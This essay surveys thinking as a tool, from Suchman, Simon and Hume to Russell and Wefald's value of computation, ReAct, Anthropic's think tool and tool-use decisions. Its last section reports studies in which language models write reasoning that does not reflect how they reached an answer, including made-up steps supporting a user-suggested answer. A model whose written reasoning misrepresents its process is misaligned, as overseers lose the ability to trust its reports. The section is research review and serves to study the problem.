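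In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied that a plan does not have to be a rigid list of movements. It can include instructions for what to do if the current pulls left, and the planner can revise it whenever she sees something new. They also examined programs that other researchers had presented as alternatives to symbolic planning, including Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, which controlled a penguin in a video game full of hostile bees. Pengi made no plan for the game as a whole, but it kept track of things like "the bee I am chasing". Vera and Simon counted this as a symbol because it stood for a particular bee and affected what the program did next.

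Suchman answered that she had not denied that people use symbols or plans. She wanted to know how they relate a plan to their circumstances. Vera and Simon showed that symbolic systems can respond to circumstances, and that the contrast between planning and reacting is less sharp than some of their opponents had suggested. But as they broadened the idea of a symbolic plan, their claim ruled out less. If the idea covers any internal state that stands for something and guides a response, it may include the metal strip in a thermostat, though hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat plans.

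No plan for the rapids could specify everything either. "Keep left of the rock" leaves open how hard to pull on the paddle, and an instruction about pulling would leave open how to grip the paddle. Simon could answer, as Fodor did, that the instructions end in movements the body makes without further instructions. Even if Suchman and Simon agreed about nearly everything the canoeist does, she would call those movements skill and he would call them the lowest level of a symbolic process.

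Suchman's canoeist uses her plan as a tool. She makes it for a purpose, consults it while it helps, and then drops it. Some products of thought, such as plans, lists of pros and cons and memorised sums, can therefore be tools in the ordinary sense. But she decides when to drop the plan by judging how things are going, and it is much less clear that this judgement is also a tool.

### Can a tool be part of its user?

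Thinking could be a tool even though it is not separate from the thinker, because "tool" names a role that a part of the user can play. A gardener who presses soil down with her palm is using her hand much as she would use a trowel. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle called the hand a tool of tools and compared the soul to it.

But enough of the gardener has to remain to use her tools. If she lost a hand, she could still decide what to plant and pick up the trowel with the other one. She could also manage without some of her ways of thinking. If she forgot her multiplication tables, for example, she could look for a calculator. If she lost every ability to notice, compare, remember and judge, she might still be hungry, but she could not choose a way to deal with her hunger or tell whether it was working. Desire alone would not be enough, since wanting lunch does not include knowing how to get it.

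So the picture of an owner and a tool fits many parts of a person's thinking but not her thinking as a whole. A defender of Hume could accept this and keep Hume's claim that reason sets no final ends. The defender would only have to give up the idea that the passions are an agent inside the person, giving orders. The agent is the whole person, who has the desires and can reason about them.

The parts of a person can still make use of one another. The student's habit of glancing at clocks started her thinking, and her thinking overrode her habit of taking the streetcar. If she goes uptown often, taking the subway will become her new habit, and she will do it without thinking.

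## When a step of thinking is worth its cost

Dewey's student on 16th Street had 40 minutes to reach her appointment, and every minute she spent comparing the subway with the elevated railway left her less time to travel. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a formal theory of this trade-off. They treated each step of thinking as an action, which a person or program should choose for its effect on later actions.

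### The value of a computation

The theory gives every possible step of thinking a value:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking

All three terms have to be in the same unit, such as money or points in a game. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that an agent should stop thinking and act when no available step has a positive value.

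Suppose someone can choose between a safe option that pays 5 and a risky one that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is worth 4 on average, so without further thought she should take the safe one. Now suppose that thinking would reveal how the risky option will turn out. With probability 0.4 she would learn that it pays, and take the 10. With probability 0.6 she would learn that it does not, and take the 5. Her expected payoff after thinking is:

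0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

Thinking raises her expected payoff from 5 to 7. It is worth doing at a cost of 1, which leaves a net gain of 1, but at a cost of 3 she would end up 1 worse off than by taking the safe option.

Thinking is valuable to her only because it might change her choice. If the safe option paid 10, she would take it whatever she learned, so thinking would be worth nothing, however uncertain she was. Thinking is also worth less when it is unreliable. If her judgment of the risky option were right only 80% of the time, her expected payoff after thinking would be 6, and at a cost of 1 she would just break even.

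The theory draws on Ronald Howard's work on how much it is worth paying to learn a fact, as an oil company might pay for a test well. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) applies this idea to information that comes from thinking. Unlike a test well, thinking provides no new evidence. The answer to a long sum already follows from the digits on the page, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing by calculating it. Computation has value only for people and machines that need time to work out what follows from what they know.

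Game programs were an early application. A Go program can simulate how the game might continue after each possible move, but it has to decide which moves to simulate and when to stop. Many programs decided this using rules designed for a gambler choosing among slot machines, who loses money every time he tries a bad one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, pointed out that such rules make a program too reluctant to examine moves that look poor. A bad move can lose the game only if it is played, and simulating it takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Their own rules, based on the value of computation, did better at Go.

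### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement.

1. She has to choose an amount.
2. Thinking about the amount takes effort, so she also has to choose how to think about it, perhaps by a rule of thumb or a careful calculation.
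3. Choosing between those methods takes effort too, so she has to choose how to make that choice.
4. The same is true at every further level, and she never gets back to the amount.

This resembles Ryle's regress, except that each level also has a cost. In the first example, thinking at a cost of 1 brought a net gain of 1. If finding that out cost another 1.5, checking would not be worthwhile. Russell and Subramanian noted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing the best computations is often harder than making the original decision.

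Practical systems therefore use approximations. One of the simplest compares stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. This tends to end the thinking too soon, because it can take several steps to change someone's mind. Suppose the safe option again pays 5, and the risky one pays 8 if it passes two independent checks, each with probability one half, and otherwise nothing. It is worth 2 at first. Passing one check would raise it to 4, which is still less than 5, so the first check alone cannot change the decision, and anyone following the one-step rule stops immediately. But someone who carries out the second check whenever the option passes the first can expect:

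0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.75

If each check costs 0.2, she spends 0.3 on average and comes out 0.45 ahead. Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when the ideal policy would stop.

Surprisingly, the ideal policy can sometimes spend more on making a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues found an example in which one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. After one success and one failure, the thinker knows as much as she did at the start. If simulating was worth the cost then, it still is, because she cannot recover what she has already spent. This could go on for any length of time, though long runs are very unlikely. On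 average, the ideal number of steps is never more than the gain from perfect knowledge divided by the cost of a step. In the first example, where perfect knowledge was worth 2, that would be at most 20 steps at a cost of 0.1 each.

People often use cruder rules, such as taking the first option good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Thorstad imagines a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She may turn down an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and book a barely adequate one for $149. Simon's followers generally say that her booking is rational because it resulted from a sensible way of deciding. Thorstad prefers to judge the rule and the booking separately, so that a good rule can sometimes lead to a bad choice. This seems right, and it suggests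 a way out of the regress, since a rule can be good even if the person using it never worked out that it was.

Russell extended this idea to bounded optimality, the search for the best program instead of the best thought. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must do as well as any other in the environments its designers have in mind. That program may follow a fixed rule about when to stop thinking, so it never has to reason about when to stop. Its designers still have to find it, and they can't do so by trying every program, because one only 1,000 bits long could take about 10^301 different forms.

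### Written thoughts as actions

Language models made it easy to include thoughts among a system's possible actions, because a model produces both as text. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed PaLM-540B, a language model from Google, a few examples in which a person had written down thoughts between actions, then gave it a new task. Allowing thoughts expanded the model's choices from A, the set of ordinary actions, to A ∪ L, which also includes L, the set of everything the model could write. An ordinary action, such as a search, brings back a result, while a thought only adds to the text that the model reads before its next step.

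In a text-based household game, for example, a model that did not write out its thoughts looked for a pepper shaker at a sink that had none. It did not account for the shaker's absence and kept attempting impossible actions. A written note that the sink had no pepper shaker could have prevented this.

Yao and colleagues also gave the model two tests of factual knowledge. In HotpotQA, it had to combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and in Fever, it had to check whether claims were true. Its ordinary actions were simple ways of searching Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

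| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Thoughts and actions | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Thoughts only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| The same, but searching when no answer had a majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions improved both scores by about 2 percentage points. The last method did considerably better, and it resembles a rough estimate of the value of computation. When the model's own answers disagree, a search is more likely to change the final answer, and so more likely to be worthwhile. Producing 21 answers to check for disagreement takes a lot of computation, but Yao and colleagues found that three to five were enough to match the method that used 21 answers and no search.

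They reported much larger gains on the household game, where their method beat imitation-trained systems by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes their explanation. It attributes success in the game to example problems that closely resembled the task, and reports no benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. Both studies used models that had learned the method from a few examples in a prompt. Developers have since begun to train models with rewards for correct answers, so a model can learn for itself when writing out its thoughts helps.

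### When reward teaches a system to think

A thought brings no reward itself and leaves the outside world unchanged, so it is not obvious why reward should ever lead a system to think. Hanna and Corrado (2025) investigated this in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using a model in which a system has an internal thought state as well as a situation in the world. At each step it takes either an ordinary action or a thought, and a thought changes only the internal state. Thinking delays the reward and so lowers its value, because each step of delay multiplies that value by γ, a number below 1.

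They proved that the best possible policy never thinks. If a system has k thoughts before acting, the delay multiplies its reward by γ^k, and it could have had the full reward by taking the same action immediately. So thinking is useful only to a system that does not yet act as well as it could. Suppose acting at once earns 5 on average and acting after one thought earns 7. If γ is 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, so thinking first earns more. In Russell and Wefald's terms, the thought has a value of 7 − 5 − 0.7 = 1.3, where 0.7 is the reward lost to the delay. The system should stop thinking when another thought would add less reward than the delay takes away.

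A step of thinking helps only if the system already has a better way of behaving that the thought can trigger. Hanna and Corrado demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid. They first trained a program to imitate an agent that produced the signal A before heading for the lower right corner and the signal B before heading for the upper left. The signals had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the program only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to produce A, walk to the first corner, produce B and walk to the second.

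Programs without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without the signals. A program that had the training but could not produce the signals learned much more slowly. It could use its own movements in place of the signals, because moving down two or three times in a row tended to set off its habit of heading for the lower right corner. The signals were useful for their effect on the program that produced them, like the knot in a handkerchief that Vygotsky described.

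To see whether language models also benefit from thoughts, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 of them to add up five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, no model gave the right answer more than 7.2% of the time. When the prompt included the partial sums, the scores ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. But the researchers had written those partial sums, so the model only had to do the last addition. The test shows that models can use intermediate results, but it doesn't show whether they would have produced correct ones.

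Hanna and Corrado also assumed that rewards are never negative. A system that expected only penalties could do best by thinking forever, because that would postpone them. They also assumed that the world doesn't change while the system thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving.

### Reasoning or calling a tool

A language model that can search the web or run a program has to choose between using those tools and reasoning further on its own. In *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) proposed treating internal reasoning and external tools as equivalent ways of getting knowledge. They later gave a rule for choosing between them. The model should reason if it estimates that its chance of solving the problem alone is at or above some threshold, and call a tool otherwise. A model that overestimates its chances will overthink,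 for example by trying to deduce today's weather, while one that underestimates them will "overact" by looking up things it already knows.

Thinking and calling a tool are equivalent only as sources of knowledge. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the value of computation to AI agents that operate computer screens, notes that a tool may carry out actions as well as return information. An agent can think repeatedly about deleting a file without affecting it, but calling the tool that deletes it may be irreversible.

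Wang and colleagues argued in *Position*, a paper revised for a 2026 conference, that agents should call external tools only when they cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning. One of their reasons is that unnecessary delegation can hold back how a model's own reasoning develops. Something similar seems to have happened to the Turkish pupils who let a chatbot do their mathematics. But a model whose weights stay the same does not get better at arithmetic by practising it, so this reason applies mainly during training.

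Based on the value of computation, a tool can be worth using even when a finished model doesn't strictly need it. If a model can reliably multiply two long numbers by writing a page of working, a calculator that gives the same answer immediately is still the better choice. Wu, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, allow for such cases by judging a web search on whether the model needs it, whether it would help, and whether it is worth the resources it uses.

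### A tool for thinking

In March 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) introduced a tool that a model could call to stop and reason. The model calls it the way it would call a search engine, but the input is a thought, which the software adds to a log. The tool finds no information and changes no data. In a post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that it does nothing at all.

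Anthropic tested the thinking tool on simulated customer service, in which its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to follow a company's rules while using other tools to handle requests. For an airline, the success rate rose from 37.0% without the tool to 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about requests. For a shop, where the rules were easier to follow, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. In a separate test on programming problems, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average.

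Much of the airline gain depended on the examples. Without them, the tool did about as well as "extended thinking", in which the model reasons before it starts its response. Anthropic did not report a test with the examples and no tool, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point gain came from the tool itself and how much from the examples' advice on what to think about.

Anthropic found that the think tool didn't help when the model had to make only one tool call or follow simple instructions, though it still made the model produce more text. Russell and Wefald's formula explains this. If the model's first choice is already good, more thinking takes time and has almost no chance of leading to a better one. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved since its release.

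### The chooser and the scale

In Hanna and Corrado's model, a single policy selects both thoughts and ordinary actions, so deciding whether to think doesn't require a second agent inside the system that uses thinking as its tool. But the policy has to respond to whether a thought is worthwhile, and it gets this ability from training or from its designers.

The formula also needs ratings of the possible results, and thinking can change those ratings. Suppose the person choosing between a job she has always hoped for and living near a parent who is ill currently rates the job at 5 and living near her parent at 4. After careful thought, she would still rate the job at 5 but would rate living near her parent at 8, so thinking would change her choice. Ignoring the time and effort it takes, thinking has a value of −1 by her present ratings, because she would get a 4 instead of a 5, and a value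 of 3 by her later ratings, because she would get an 8 instead of a 5. The formula doesn't determine which set of ratings to use.

One solution is to treat both sets as estimates of what she really wants, with the later set better informed. The formula then works as it did for the risky option, whose payoff was also uncertain. But this assumes there is already a fact about what she wants. If people partly form their ends by deliberating, as Dewey thought, there may be no such fact until she has finished. Hanna and Corrado's programs didn't have this problem only because the researchers had fixed the reward in advance.

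### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A thought has to improve what a system does to be useful, but it doesn't have to explain truthfully why the system does it. People who read a model's written reasoning often assume that it does both. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions reduced models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their written reasoning, and justified whatever answer they had picked. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that when researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that it sometimes made up plausible steps to support an answer someone had given it.

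*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which the model can often do without following the steps it writes down.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, replaced one step of its reasoning with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

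| Type of problem | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The error carried through more often when the problems were harder for the model. The kind of error mattered much less. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error carried through in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics. They found the same pattern in a small Llama model and a weaker one in a third model, whose training in reasoning had made it better at resisting the errors. The strongest current models are far more capable, so these percentages may not apply to them, and a problem that was hard for Gemma may be easy for them.

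Written steps may still be useful in school mathematics despite the 3.9% figure, because a model that recovers from one wrong step may depend on the others, including those it writes afterwards. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell whether a model had ignored an error or corrected it. Of the continuations where the error did no harm, between 4% and 89% were classed as ignoring it, depending on the instructions they gave the sorting program. The addition test also suggests that steps can matter a great deal in simple arithmetic, since the models rarely got the sum right without the partial sums.

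Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) fits this pattern, because written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. The review also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Since the extra text takes time and cannot change the answer, its value of computation is negative. The text may still be useful to a pupil who wants to see the method, because the written steps are part of the answer she wants.
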